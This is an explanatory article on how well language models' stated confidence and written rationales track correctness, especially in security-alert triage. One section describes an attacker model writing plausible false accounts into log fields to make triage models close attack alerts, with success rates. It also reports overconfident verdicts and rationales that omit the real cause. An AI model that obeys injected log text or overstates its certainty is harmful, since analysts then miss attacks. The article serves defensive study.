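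Reasoning models usually go through another kind of training, which gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. Damani and colleagues point out that this rewards a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer and does not penalize certainty in a wrong answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63%, but the model ended with an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, the same scores it would get by stating 100% confidence in every answer.

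Asking a model about a claim can also raise its stated confidence in that claim. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, argue that models are suggestible when they have little information about a claim, so seeing it in the prompt makes them more likely to accept it. A model might give 60% to the claim that an actor was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. To test this, they had Qwen3-8B rate ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions. Since the candidates mostly exclude each other, their probabilities should add up to no more than 100%. The total often exceeded 100%, and it was higher on average for questions the model had answered wrongly.

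### An internal signal that the stated number misses

A model's internal state may contain better information about its accuracy than the confidence it states. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Miao and Ungar had three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answer each question 50 times, and took the share of right answers as the model's true accuracy on that question. They then fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations that predicts this accuracy before the model starts to answer. The probe's weights define a direction in the space of possible activations.

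In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated with accuracy at 0.80, although the prompt didn't mention confidence. A second probe predicted the number the model would state. The two probes' directions were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer. Their outputs can still be correlated across questions, which is why stated confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones better than chance.

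When Miao and Ungar requested both a confidence rating and a solution in one prompt, the directions for confidence and accuracy pointed partly opposite ways, with a cosine as low as −0.63. They call this reasoning contamination. The rating came before the solution, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an agent rates its verdict after investigating an alert.

They used these findings to correct the stated number by steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the activations while the model writes. To find the vector, they asked the same questions under 11 instructions that encouraged different levels of confidence. For each question, they subtracted the average activations when the model stated low confidence (below 25%) from those when it stated high confidence (above 75%), then averaged the differences across questions. Adding more of this vector raised the stated confidence,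 and subtracting the vector lowered it. For each new question, they took a target from the accuracy probe and chose the steering strength that would bring the stated number close to it.

| Model, on mathematics problems | ECE before steering | ECE after steering | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 4.0 times |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 | 10.6 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 3.4 times |

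Miao and Ungar summarise the improvement as four- to sevenfold, which doesn't match these figures. They also averaged the steered confidence over 50 replies per question, so a single reply would be noisier. Steering requires access to a model's activations, which companies that sell models as a service generally don't give. A team with this access could display the probe's estimate directly and skip the steering. That estimate may be more useful for triage than the steering, though a probe for alerts would have to be trained on alerts with known outcomes.

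A test of another small model supports the idea that a model's stated confidence leaves out information present in its activations. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026), Gemma 3 4B's stated confidence on trivia questions had an AUROC of 0.55, while a probe of its activations reached 0.81.

### Stated numbers, token probabilities and repeated answers

Users can get token probabilities from some models without access to the activations, and they can measure agreement between repeated answers from the answers alone. The table compares these scores in three tests. Cacioli tested Gemma 3 4B, Damani and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B after the right-or-wrong training described above, and Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o.

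| Model and questions | Confidence score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, trivia | stated number | not reported | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 4B, trivia | spread of first-token probabilities | not reported | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | stated number | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | probability of the answer's tokens | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o with written reasoning, trivia | stated confidence | 0.31 | 0.54 |
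| GPT-4o with written reasoning, trivia | probability of the answer's tokens | 0.03 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | agreement between repeated answers | 0.01 | 0.62 |

Token probabilities separate correct from incorrect answers better than stated confidence does in all three tests, but this does not always hold. For an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B that wrote out its reasoning, Abbasli and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.66 for stated confidence and 0.63 for token probabilities. Written reasoning also makes token probabilities less useful, because a model usually reaches its answer while reasoning, as Damani and colleagues note. GPT-4o's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.77 without written reasoning.

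Neither token probabilities nor stated confidence scores are consistently better calibrated. On mathematics problems, Miao and Ungar found an expected calibration error of 0.68 to 0.75 for token probabilities, far worse than the 0.15 to 0.36 for stated scores. Poor calibration matters less than poor discrimination, which rescaling cannot fix.

In Wang and Stengel-Eskin's comparison, agreement between repeated answers was the strongest existing method overall, but it requires running the model several times for every verdict. Cacioli reports an AUROC of 0.999 for what he calls self-consistency, which he measures as the number of correct answers in ten repeated attempts. Computing this requires the answer key, so no SOC could use it on a live alert.

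Models can also give consistent answers, or rate their answers highly, when they repeat a common misconception. Abbasli and colleagues tested this with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat false beliefs. When GPT-4o rated each claim in its own answers, the ECE was 0.41. Cross-examination, which probes an answer for contradictions, lowered the ECE to 0.11, but the resulting scores had an AUROC of 0.41, so they did not help identify wrong answers. This weakness is a particular concern for triage because attackers write phishing emails to suggest a false premise.

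### Prompts that bring in other answers

People become less overconfident when they consider why they might be wrong, and several methods try to produce the same effect in models. Chhikara listed the right answer and three plausible wrong ones in the prompt. GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.45 to 0.04 on the hardest questions. On the easiest questions, it rose slightly, from 0.071 to 0.083, and GPT-4-turbo also became less well calibrated.

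Much of the gain came from making the task easier, since GPT-4o's accuracy on the hard questions rose from 35% to 73%. The method also requires putting the right answer in the prompt, which is impossible when that answer is unknown. In triage the possible labels are known, but a prompt that asks for "benign" or "malicious" already lists both, so the method can add little.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin have the model produce the alternatives itself. Their method, DINCO, gets the model's confidence in each alternative separately, then adds these to its confidence in the original answer. If the sum is more than 1, DINCO divides the confidence in the original answer by it. For example, if a model gives 0.9 to "this email is malicious" and 0.6 to "this email is benign", the corrected confidence in "malicious" is 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.6. A second model reduces the weight of alternatives that repeat each other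 or don't contradict the original answer. DINCO then averages the result with a measure of how well the model's answers agree when it is given the same question several times.

On two sets of short factual questions, DINCO reduced ECE by an average of 0.077 and 0.092 compared with the best existing method. With ten calls to the model, it also did better than agreement alone with 100 calls. DINCO divides the model's confidence in an answer by its total confidence in that answer and the alternatives. This helps when the model accepts contradictory claims. If the model gives 0.95 to a wrong answer and almost nothing to the alternatives, the score barely changes.

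### Training that rewards calibration

Damani and colleagues changed the reward used to train reasoning models. With c for the stated confidence, the new reward is

reward = outcome − (c − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score of that one answer. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. Stating 100% earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, while stating 60% earns 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36, so the honest number pays better.

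Damani and colleagues prove that when the reward uses the Brier score, a model gets the highest average reward by giving the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states p as its confidence, the average reward is p². Giving an answer that is certainly wrong with a confidence of zero therefore earns no reward. The result can fail for scores with no upper limit on the penalty, such as the logarithmic score.

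| Qwen2.5-7B trained on HotpotQA | Right answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other sets of questions, ordinary reward | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other sets of questions, calibration reward | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The new reward hardly affected accuracy, and the improvement in discrimination carried over to unfamiliar questions. Calibration carried over less well. An ECE of 0.21 is still large, and the trained model sometimes assigned high confidence to contradictory answers. Telling the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34.

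Wang and colleagues found that calibration rewards leave much of the clustering in confidence scores in place. A model learns only from the confidence scores it tries during training. If it writes 95% in 98 out of 100 attempts, it can learn from only two attempts that a lower score would have earned more reward. The team trained Qwen3-8B with the reward from Damani and colleagues, then compared its results on two mathematics benchmarks. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder one, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

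The remedy, CalibSFT, adds a round of training on examples with varied confidence before the reward training. The target confidence for each answer is halfway between the share of 50 collected answers to the same question that were right and the answer's own outcome, counted as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 20 of the 50 were right, a right answer gets a target of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.2. The added round lowered ECE from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other subjects. AUROC improved less, from 0.82 to 0.86 on mathematics and from 0.69 to 0.71 on other subjects.

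Examples of low confidence seem to be essential, as the constant 0.9 from Canale's models suggested. Cacioli's planned experiment with Gemma 3 4B left out the questions that the model usually got wrong, so nearly all the examples had high confidence targets, and AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.51. When he put those questions back, AUROC rose to 0.77. The model then stated almost only 5% or 95% confidence, and those answers were right 22% and 77% of the time, respectively. It also answered fewer questions correctly, 50% instead of 57%. Cacioli put the questions back after seeing the first result, so the finding needs replication.

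### Confidence expressed in words

Researchers have done much less testing of confidence stated in words. Cacioli asked his seven small models to choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", instead of giving a number. Five models got fewer than 5% of the answers right, and the other two gave a usable reply to fewer than a third of the questions. The experiment therefore shows that asking for confidence can damage the answers, but it provides little evidence on whether the phrases track correctness.

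Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the calibration reward to state its confidence as either numbers or the labels "low", "medium" and "high". The labels tracked correctness, though less closely than the numbers, with an AUROC of 0.74 against 0.82 on mathematics and 0.64 against 0.69 on other subjects. Some loss is unavoidable, because answers that share a label cannot be ranked against each other. On the other subjects, the labels were better calibrated than the numbers, with an ECE of 0.24 against 0.33.

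These labels came from a fixed list that the model had learned to use for this purpose. Phrases in a triage summary, such as "likely phishing" or "all indicators point to phishing", don't come from such a list, so results for labels or numbers may not carry over to them. A SOC can check its own agent by counting how often verdicts with each phrase are right. If verdicts with "likely" are right 90% of the time and verdicts with "all indicators point to" are right 91% of the time, the stronger wording gives an analyst almost no reason to check less.

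## How well stated confidence matches correctness on security tasks

Results on trivia and mathematics may not carry over to security, where attackers try to make their activity look normal. Researchers have measured confidence directly on code that models wrote, on simulated alerts and on real alerts from a large SOC.

### Models rating the security of their own code

Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next write code and then rate how likely it was to be secure. They used 100 Python tasks, each prone to a particular kind of vulnerability. Each model wrote 20 programs per task at each of six levels of randomness, for a total of 36,000 programs across the three models. Siddiq and colleagues ran every program against functional tests and an attack, and counted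 it as secure only if it worked and the attack failed.

The study obtained confidence scores in four ways. The first was to ask the model, after it had written the code, for the probability that the code was secure. The second was to ask the same question after having the model list possible vulnerabilities. The third, used for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini, was to combine the probabilities of the code's own tokens. The fourth was to take the share of programs that passed the tests, out of the 20 written for each task.

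The table shows the results of simply asking the model how likely each program is to be secure. "False Trust" is the share of all programs that were insecure but that the model gave at least a 0.8 probability of being secure.

| Model | Secure programs | ECE | Brier score | False Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 14% | 0.46 | 0.38 | 33.9% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 17% | 0.25 | 0.26 | 17.5% |
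| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 6% | 0.41 | 0.37 | 38.3% |

All three Brier scores are worse than the 0.25 that a model would get by always giving a confidence of 0.5. Other tables in the paper give lower figures, with no explanation, for what appear to be the same measurements. For example, GPT-4o-mini's False Trust rate is about 17% in those tables.

At least 70% of GPT-4o-mini's highly rated programs were insecure. Of all its programs, 34% were insecure and highly rated, while at most 14% were secure and highly rated, because only 14% were secure. In their discussion, Siddiq and colleagues mistakenly treat the 34% figure, the False Trust rate, as the share of highly rated programs that were insecure.

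Part of the calibration error arises because the request told the models to assume that their code passed its functional tests, but the scoring counted code that failed those tests as insecure. When Siddiq and colleagues kept only working code, the calibration errors fell to 0.29, 0.15 and 0.29. They present this filtering as a way to reduce overconfidence, but it is also a fairer measurement, because the models had rated their code on the assumption that it worked.

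The alternatives to asking the model for its confidence also had problems. Token probabilities had an ECE of about 0.80, since they measure how predictable the code is as text, and insecure code can be very predictable. The share of programs that passed the tests was almost perfectly calibrated, but computing it requires running the tests, which already reveal the answer. When the model listed vulnerabilities first, calibration depended heavily on the randomness setting. GPT-4o-mini's ECE was 0.55 with no randomness and 0.12 at a setting of 0.6.

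Calibration was worse on larger projects. Siddiq and colleagues gave the models 125 tasks that each required repairing a known vulnerability in an existing project, and the average ECE was about 0.7 for all three models. Many of the repairs didn't build, which accounts for much of the increase, but the ECE was still about 0.5 among those that did.

A model that rates its own code may overlook a flaw for the same reason it introduced the flaw. These error rates don't carry over to triage, because an agent that judges an alert is assessing someone else's activity. They do show that models can state high confidence in their answers to a security question when most of those answers are wrong.

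### A confidence threshold in simulated triage

Canale's experiment is closer to a SOC's work, although it comes from a single-author preprint and uses simulated telemetry. The simulated company has 200 employees, and its logs contain attacks as well as harmless activity that resembles them. The main triage run, scored over a day and a half, included 73 attacks. The detection stage caught 39 of them and raised 114 alerts, of which 65 were real and 49 were false.

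Each alert then went to a language model, either Gemini 3.1 flash-lite or the more capable Gemini 4. A benign verdict with a confidence of at least 0.7 closed the alert. An attack can raise several alerts, so Canale counted an attack as lost only if all its alerts were closed.

| Triage | False alarms left per day | Attack alerts closed | Detected attacks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| no model | 32.7 | none | none |
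| flash-lite | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 |
| flash-lite, stricter policy | 7.3 | 17 of 59 | 11 of 39 |

The 59 attack alerts are those in which the model's input included at least one event from a scored attack. Both models removed about 90% of the false alarms from the queue, but they also removed 31% to 44% of the detected attacks. Analysts could not correct these mistakes because the software acted on the confidence score before anyone saw the alert.

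The stricter policy let flash-lite close an alert only if its confidence was at least 0.9 and the detection stage's own risk score was below 0.9. This recovered 6 of the 17 lost attacks, at the price of 4.6 more false alarms a day. Multiplying the daily rates by the day and a half of scoring shows which closures the policy stopped:

| Flash-lite's benign verdicts | On attack alerts | On false alarms |
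|---|---|---|
| closed the alert at 0.7 or more | 31 | 45 |
| still closed it under the stricter policy | 17 | 38 |
| no longer closed it | 14 | 7 |

Only 38 (69%) of the 55 verdicts in the second row were right, although all 55 had a stated confidence of at least 0.9. Flash-lite was therefore overconfident at the level where the policy relied on it most.

Two-thirds of the closures that the policy stopped were of alerts that were attacks, which suggests that it picked out errors fairly well. But the policy used both stated confidence and the risk score, and the risk score may explain the result, because alerts with a high risk score are more likely to be attacks whatever confidence the model states. Canale would have had to apply each condition alone to separate the two effects.

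A later version of the system comes close to doing this for confidence. It sent all high-risk alerts straight to analysts, so only the confidence threshold could stop the model from closing the rest. In one two-day run, the threshold stopped 26 of flash-lite's closures and 16 of Gemini 4's. It therefore had some effect of its own, but these counts don't show how many of those alerts were attacks.

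Canale also reports Brier scores of 0.25 and 0.18 for the two models' stated confidence, but doesn't say which model got which score. Flash-lite comes first in the neighbouring results, so 0.25 is probably its score and 0.18 Gemini 4's. A model that stated 0.5 for every alert would also score 0.25. A score of 0.18 is better, but a model that is right 76% of the time would get the same score by stating 0.76 every time. Neither score is evidence that the confidence values separated right verdicts from wrong ones.

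### What a constant 0.9 did to the threshold

Canale also fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to do the triage. As mentioned earlier, this model gave a confidence of 0.9 on every alert because all its training examples had that score. Canale then trained some versions with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct verdicts and valid citations. The reward didn't depend on the stated confidence, so it didn't train the model to change that score.

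Because these models' stated confidence was always 0.9, the stricter policy's confidence condition stopped none of their benign verdicts. It would have stopped all of them if the training examples had used 0.89. The evidence in an alert would have made no difference in either case.

Canale placed the fine-tuned models in the later version of the system and ran it on three simulated two-day periods. The detection stage caught 127 attacks, of which 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's verdict. The remaining 25 depended on the model:

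| Model making the decision | Attacks lost, out of 25 | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, one round of training on examples | 15 | always 0.9 |
| the same, plus reinforcement learning | 4 | always 0.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, two rounds of training on examples | 0 | always 0.9 |
| Gemini 4 | 0 | varied |

An analyst who saw only the confidence score could not have told the first model from the third. Gemini 4 had a clean record at first but missed four attacks in three further runs. Canale concludes that the safeguard against missed attacks was limiting in advance which alerts the model could close, and recommends leaving stated confidence out of the training examples and computing a score separately rather than taking it from the model's text.

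### Correcting scores with past alerts

The simplest such computation is the relabelling described earlier, which replaces each stated confidence with the share of past verdicts at that level that were right. Platt scaling does this by fitting a smooth S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression by fitting a series of rising steps. Both are post-hoc methods, meaning they correct the scores without retraining the model.

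When right and wrong verdicts have the same stated confidence, a correction needs additional information to separate them. Siddiq and colleagues added such information by combining stated confidence with counts of 16 risky code patterns, such as calls to functions that execute arbitrary text. They used the resulting scores to choose programs for automatic repair, which succeeded on at most 2.4% of those programs. This result is mainly evidence about how well the models can fix code.

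A correction also requires many labelled alerts, especially at high confidence. Suppose 2% of the verdicts in the highest-confidence group are wrong. A sample of 100 such verdicts will contain no errors about 13% of the time, and the team would then display 100% confidence for that group.

### A second model that judges the verdict

Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, tested two other sources of confidence on real alerts. The team works at CrowdStrike, which sells automated triage. The alerts came from Windows computers, and people in a large SOC had labelled them benign or malicious. The team trained its models on 388,336 alerts from eight weeks, chose settings on 59,162 from the next two weeks and tested the models on 42,686 from the following week.

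One system, trained from a 30-billion-parameter model, wrote only a verdict, and its confidence score was the probability of the verdict token. The other, built on the same model, wrote out its reasoning first. This improved its verdicts but made the token probability useless as a confidence score, because the reasoning had already determined the verdict.

Khanna and colleagues therefore trained a second copy of the model as a calibrator. It reads the alert, the reasoning and the verdict, then answers "correct" or "incorrect", and the probability it assigns to "correct" becomes the confidence score. To create training examples, they had the first model judge each training alert four times and marked each verdict as right or wrong. Without this training, the copy gave scores that clustered near 0.73, and no threshold on those scores could pick out a set of benign verdicts reliable enough to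 act on.

Analysts at the SOC were comfortable closing alerts automatically if 98% of the benign verdicts were right, and prioritising alerts if 99% of the malicious verdicts were right. The team chose confidence thresholds that met these targets on the two middle weeks. The table shows how well the thresholds met them in the following week. "Coverage" is the share of all benign or all malicious alerts that received the right verdict with confidence above the threshold.

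| Verdicts above the threshold | Right, middle weeks | Right, test week | Coverage, test week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, verdict only | 98.9% | 98.3% | 21.8% |
| Benign, reasoning and calibrator | 98.0% | 90.8% | 64.8% |
| Malicious, verdict only | 99.0% | 98.3% | 34.7% |
| Malicious, reasoning and calibrator | 99.0% | 98.9% | 53.0% |

For malicious verdicts, the calibrator was clearly better, covering more alerts with slightly fewer errors. For benign verdicts, the reported gain of 43 percentage points in coverage came with a much higher error rate in the test week. Of every 1,000 alerts that the calibrated system would have closed, 92 were malicious, compared with 17 for the simpler system and an intended limit of 20. By the cost threshold explained earlier, if 98% of closed alerts are benign, closing them makes sense when a missed attack costs less than 49 times as much as a false alarm.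 At the calibrated system's 90.8%, a missed attack would have to cost less than about ten times as much.

Khanna and colleagues attribute the drop to lower accuracy of the underlying verdicts in the test week. Their selection procedure probably also contributed, because they kept the version of the calibrator that did best on the middle weeks, which makes its results on those weeks look better than they would on new data. Change affected the simpler system too. At a lower confidence threshold, the share of its benign verdicts that were right fell from 95.7% to 89.2%.

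The calibrator's scores were mostly either very high or very low. This suits software that must either close an alert or leave it open, but it gives analysts little help in ordering the alerts left open, because most of those would have similarly low scores.

The team also gave 1,000 test alerts to general models without special training and compared only their verdicts. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the best confidence scores on ConfidenceBench, was right in 54% of its benign verdicts. To be calibrated on those verdicts, it would have needed an average stated confidence of about 54%. Good scores on general questions therefore don't replace a test on the SOC's own alerts.

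### A guarantee that can be worthless

Conformal risk control takes a different approach, setting a limit on errors and sending doubtful alerts to a person. Li (2026), in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, applied it to language models that label network attacks with one of four techniques, such as password guessing or scanning. For a limit of 5%, the method works as follows:

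1. For each labelled past attack, it measures how poorly the model's probabilities fit the true label. The measure is 1 minus the probability that the model gave that label, after rescaling so that the four attack labels add up to 1.
2. It chooses a cutoff that about 95% of these values don't exceed.
3. For a new alert, it computes the same value for every possible label and keeps the labels at or below the cutoff.
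4. If exactly one label remains, the system applies it automatically. Otherwise it abstains, and an analyst decides.

Suppose the model gives password guessing a probability of 0.90 and scanning 0.06. Subtracting each from 1 gives values of 0.10 and 0.94, and the system keeps only labels whose values are below a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.5, it keeps only password guessing and acts. If the model had often been confidently wrong in the past, the cutoff might be 0.95. The system would then keep both labels and send the alert to an analyst.

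The true label of a new alert falls outside the cutoff at most about 5% of the time, so the system acts wrongly on at most 5% of alerts. This doesn't require the model's probabilities to be calibrated. But the 5% refers to all alerts, including those left to analysts. Li writes the relation as

R = A × Q

where R is the share of all alerts on which the system acts wrongly, A is the share on which it acts, and Q is the error rate among those. A limit on R doesn't limit Q. With 1,000 alerts and a limit of 5%, a system that acts on none of them complies. So does a system that acts on 50 and gets every one wrong.

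Li noticed the problem when, in one training run, a conventional classifier met its error limit by never acting. This didn't happen again when Li retrained the classifier 20 times, so the extreme case may be rare in practice. Requiring the system to act on a minimum share of alerts prevents it. If the system must act on at least half of all alerts, and wrong actions make up at most 5% of all alerts (R), then at most 10% of its actions are wrong (Q).

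In tests with six language models, three public datasets and four error limits, the measured error stayed within the limit in 90.3% of configurations. On average, the system correctly automated 83.4% of decisions. The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of alerts, so the error can exceed the limit in some individual tests without contradicting it.

All of these alerts were attacks, so the experiment didn't test the choice between benign and malicious. For that choice, an error limit isn't an adequate test of a system, even combined with a minimum level of automation. If 1% of the alerts in a queue are malicious, a system that closes every alert misses every attack, but it handles the whole queue automatically and is wrong on only 1% of alerts, well within a 5% limit.

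A SOC would therefore need a separate limit on the share of malicious alerts that the system closes, with a cutoff calibrated only on attacks. Under the rule Li uses, a 1% limit requires at least 99 labelled attacks. With fewer, the method cannot rule out "malicious" for any alert, so the system closes none.

### When attacks or their frequency change

All of these methods assume that future alerts resemble the ones used for calibration. For conformal methods, the formal assumption is exchangeability, meaning that past and future alerts could be shuffled together without changing their statistical pattern. Attackers have a strong incentive to break this assumption by changing their tactics, and some write text into the logs to mislead the model.

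As noted earlier, a change in the share of malicious alerts alone can make a calibrated score wrong. Suppose a model recognises 90% of attacks and wrongly calls 5% of harmless alerts malicious, and that these rates stay the same:

| Malicious share of alerts | Malicious verdicts that are right | Benign verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 99.9% |
| 18% | 80% | 98% |
| 40% | 92% | 93% |

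A team that calibrated the model on a set of alerts that was 18% malicious would display 80% confidence beside each malicious verdict. On a quiet queue with 1% malicious alerts, only 15% of those verdicts would be right. In a wave of attacks, the error rate of benign verdicts would almost triple while the displayed confidence stayed the same. If only the share of malicious alerts has changed and the team knows the new share, it can correct the scores with Elkan's formula. During a wave, however, the team may not know the share until it has investigated the alerts.

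A formula fitted to earlier attacks can't correct confidence scores for attacks that look different. Canale trained a version of Qwen3-4B without ten of the 26 attack types in the simulation. The model closed 11% of the alerts from familiar types and 36% of those from unfamiliar types, always with a confidence of 0.9. After further reinforcement learning, it closed between 43% and 86% of the alerts from unfamiliar types. Correcting the scores with the model's record on familiar types would have made its verdicts on unfamiliar ones look much safer than they were.

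Canale's tests of malware detectors show the same weakness on real files, although the detectors are conventional classifiers and neural networks rather than language models. A classifier trained on three months of data separated malware from harmless files almost perfectly over the following eleven months, with an AUROC of at least 0.9986. But a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of harmless files flagged 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. A neural network that reads a program's raw bytes gave malware scores above 0.999 to 18% of harmless programs built with unfamiliar tools.

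Monthly retraining kept the first detector's detection rate between 96% and 99.5%. Canale also advises watching how many alerts a threshold produces, since a sudden rise may mean the scores have drifted. Watching the count reveals extra false alarms but not missed attacks, which a team can find only by investigating a random sample of closed alerts. The sample has to be large, because if one closed alert in 200 is an attack, a sample of 100 will contain no attacks about 61% of the time.

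## Whether written rationales reflect the evidence behind a verdict

When a confidence score doesn't distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones, the analyst can still check the facts cited in the rationale. But even if those facts are accurate, the rationale can be a poor reason to accept the verdict.

### Four properties of a rationale

Suppose an alert reports that a backup server sent 40 gigabytes to an address outside the company at 2 a.m. The agent labels the alert benign and writes: "The account that runs the nightly backups made this transfer over an encrypted connection. A search for malware alerts on the server returned no results." Every statement in this rationale is true, but the rationale still fails in three ways.

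| Property | What it requires | The backup alert |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | The records show what the rationale states. | Met. The account, the connection and the empty search are all in the logs. |
| Support | The stated facts make the verdict more likely to be right. | Not met. A thief using the backup account would leave the same records. |
| Sufficiency | The agent searched where signs of an attack would be. | Not met. It never checked who owns the outside address, and its malware search covered only ten minutes. |
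| Faithfulness | The text reports what produced the verdict. | Not met. A colleague's note on the alert reads "probably the usual backup". Without the note, the model answers "malicious", but the rationale leaves the note out. |

An analyst can check whether a rationale is true by opening the records, and whether the evidence supports the verdict by asking what an attack would have left behind. To judge whether the evidence is sufficient, the analyst needs a list of the agent's searches. To test whether the rationale is faithful, meaning that it gives the real reason for the verdict, someone has to run the model again without the suspected influence, which analysts rarely have time to do. Even a faithful rationale can give a weak reason to close the alert, such as "A colleague thinks this is the usual backup."

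### Real events and wrong verdicts

The models in Canale's simulated triage cited events by identifier, so a program could check whether those events were in the evidence. Neither Gemini model cited an event that wasn't there, but both closed many alerts about attacks. On those alerts, 56% of flash-lite's citations and 68% of Gemini 4's were to events that belonged to the attack.

The small Qwen models that Canale fine-tuned cited evidence even more accurately, because their training examples listed the events in each attack. On attack alerts, about 99% of their citations were to events from the attack. They still closed 27% of those alerts as benign after training on examples, and 16% after further reinforcement learning. On attack types left out of training, one version closed 86% of the attack alerts, even though practically all its citations were to events from the attacks. An analyst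 who opened the cited records would have been looking at the attack, and might have recognised it despite the benign verdict.

These figures cover only identifiers. A summary can misdescribe a real event, and Canale doesn't report how often that happened.

Tsegai and colleagues present an investigation in which the facts were right but didn't support the verdict. An agent found seven successful logins to one email account, all from the same internal address within three minutes. It attributed them to an attacker's script and called the alert an attack with a confidence of 0.95. The logins were real, but an email program that keeps reconnecting produces the same pattern. There were no failed logins and no logins from outside the network, and the alert was benign.

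### Stories that attackers write into the logs

A genuine log entry can contain false information, because an attacker may have written the file names, command lines or justifications it records. Canale tested this by having a second language model play the attacker. That model added text to the fields an attacker could control, received only the resulting verdict, and tried again if the triage model hadn't closed the case.

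| Triage model | Attacks tested | Closed without added text | Closed after one attempt | Closed within four attempts | Closed within eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flash-lite | 46 | 19 | 22% of the other 27 | 37% | 56% |
| Gemini 4 | 28 | 4 | 17% of the other 24 | 17% | not tested |

The successful texts were plausible accounts of routine work. Fixed texts that contained orders to the model had almost no effect, as flash-lite closed one extra case and Gemini 4 closed none. Canale's prompt included a rule to treat every field as untrusted data and never as an instruction, but the false accounts contained no instructions for the models to ignore.

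Most attempts backfired, with flash-lite classifying the activity as malicious in 85% of them and Gemini 4 in 81%. The attacker also saw the verdict after every attempt, which a real attacker often could not. Canale's stricter policy for closing alerts reduced the attacker's success rate to 30% within eight attempts against flash-lite and to 8% within four attempts against Gemini 4. Against the complete detection system, the attacker hid none of the seven attacks it targeted, because at least one other alert stayed open for each.

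When an attacker's false story misleads the AI, the analyst can open the cited record and find exactly the text the rationale describes. To test the story, they need a source the attacker can't alter, such as the team that supposedly approved the work.

### When a search returns nothing

An agent's searches can also miss the attack altogether. Tsegai and colleagues built ALERT-BENCH, published in October 2026, to study how agents choose what to look at. They replayed four days of recorded logs, including a multi-stage attack, through a working security monitoring system. An agent received one of 1,247 alerts and could search the surrounding activity but couldn't see the true label. It then escalated or dismissed the alert and justified its decision.

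The team compared five ways of organising the work, all using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025:

- Direct-Prompt makes up to three searches and decides in one pass.
- ReAct makes up to five searches and uses each result to choose the next.
- Self-Consistency runs three such investigations and takes the majority decision.
- Self-Refine investigates, then criticises and revises its own decision.
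- Chain-of-Verification investigates, then writes and answers checking questions before revising its decision.

All five approaches dismissed a large share of the 225 attack alerts, from 40% with Direct-Prompt to 70% with Chain-of-Verification. The dismissal rate depended strongly on whether the searches had returned any records. When they returned none, four of the five dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts.

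| Approach | Attack alerts dismissed when no search returned records | Attack alerts dismissed when at least one did |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 98.6% | 30.3% |
| Self-Refine | 96.2% | 37.6% |
| Direct-Prompt | 80.0% | 27.6% |

An empty result means only that nothing matched one query's search terms, machine and time window. The query may have covered the wrong hour, or the attack may have left no trace except the alert itself. In either case, the agent can truthfully write "No evidence of related malicious activity was found", but an analyst can easily take this to mean that the agent examined the surrounding activity and established that it was harmless.

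Across the five approaches, agents that had retrieved no records correctly dismissed benign alerts 937 times and wrongly dismissed attacks 211 times. Their dismissals were right 82% of the time, no more often than if they had labelled every alert benign without reading it.

The association doesn't prove that empty searches caused the dismissals, because attacks that leave few traces may be harder to recognise anyway. In four of the five approaches, agents also ran fewer searches that returned records before dismissing an alert than before escalating one. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 such searches before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation. The difference matters because a dismissed alert may never get another review.

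### Having a verdict reviewed

An agent may also write in its rationale that it reviewed its conclusion. In ALERT-BENCH, such reviews did more harm than good when the model reread its own investigation.

| Approach | Wrong decisions repaired | Right decisions broken | Main effect of the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | 16 | 79 | False alarms rose from 8 to 65. |
| Chain-of-Verification | 25 | 132 | Attacks caught fell from 121 to 67. |

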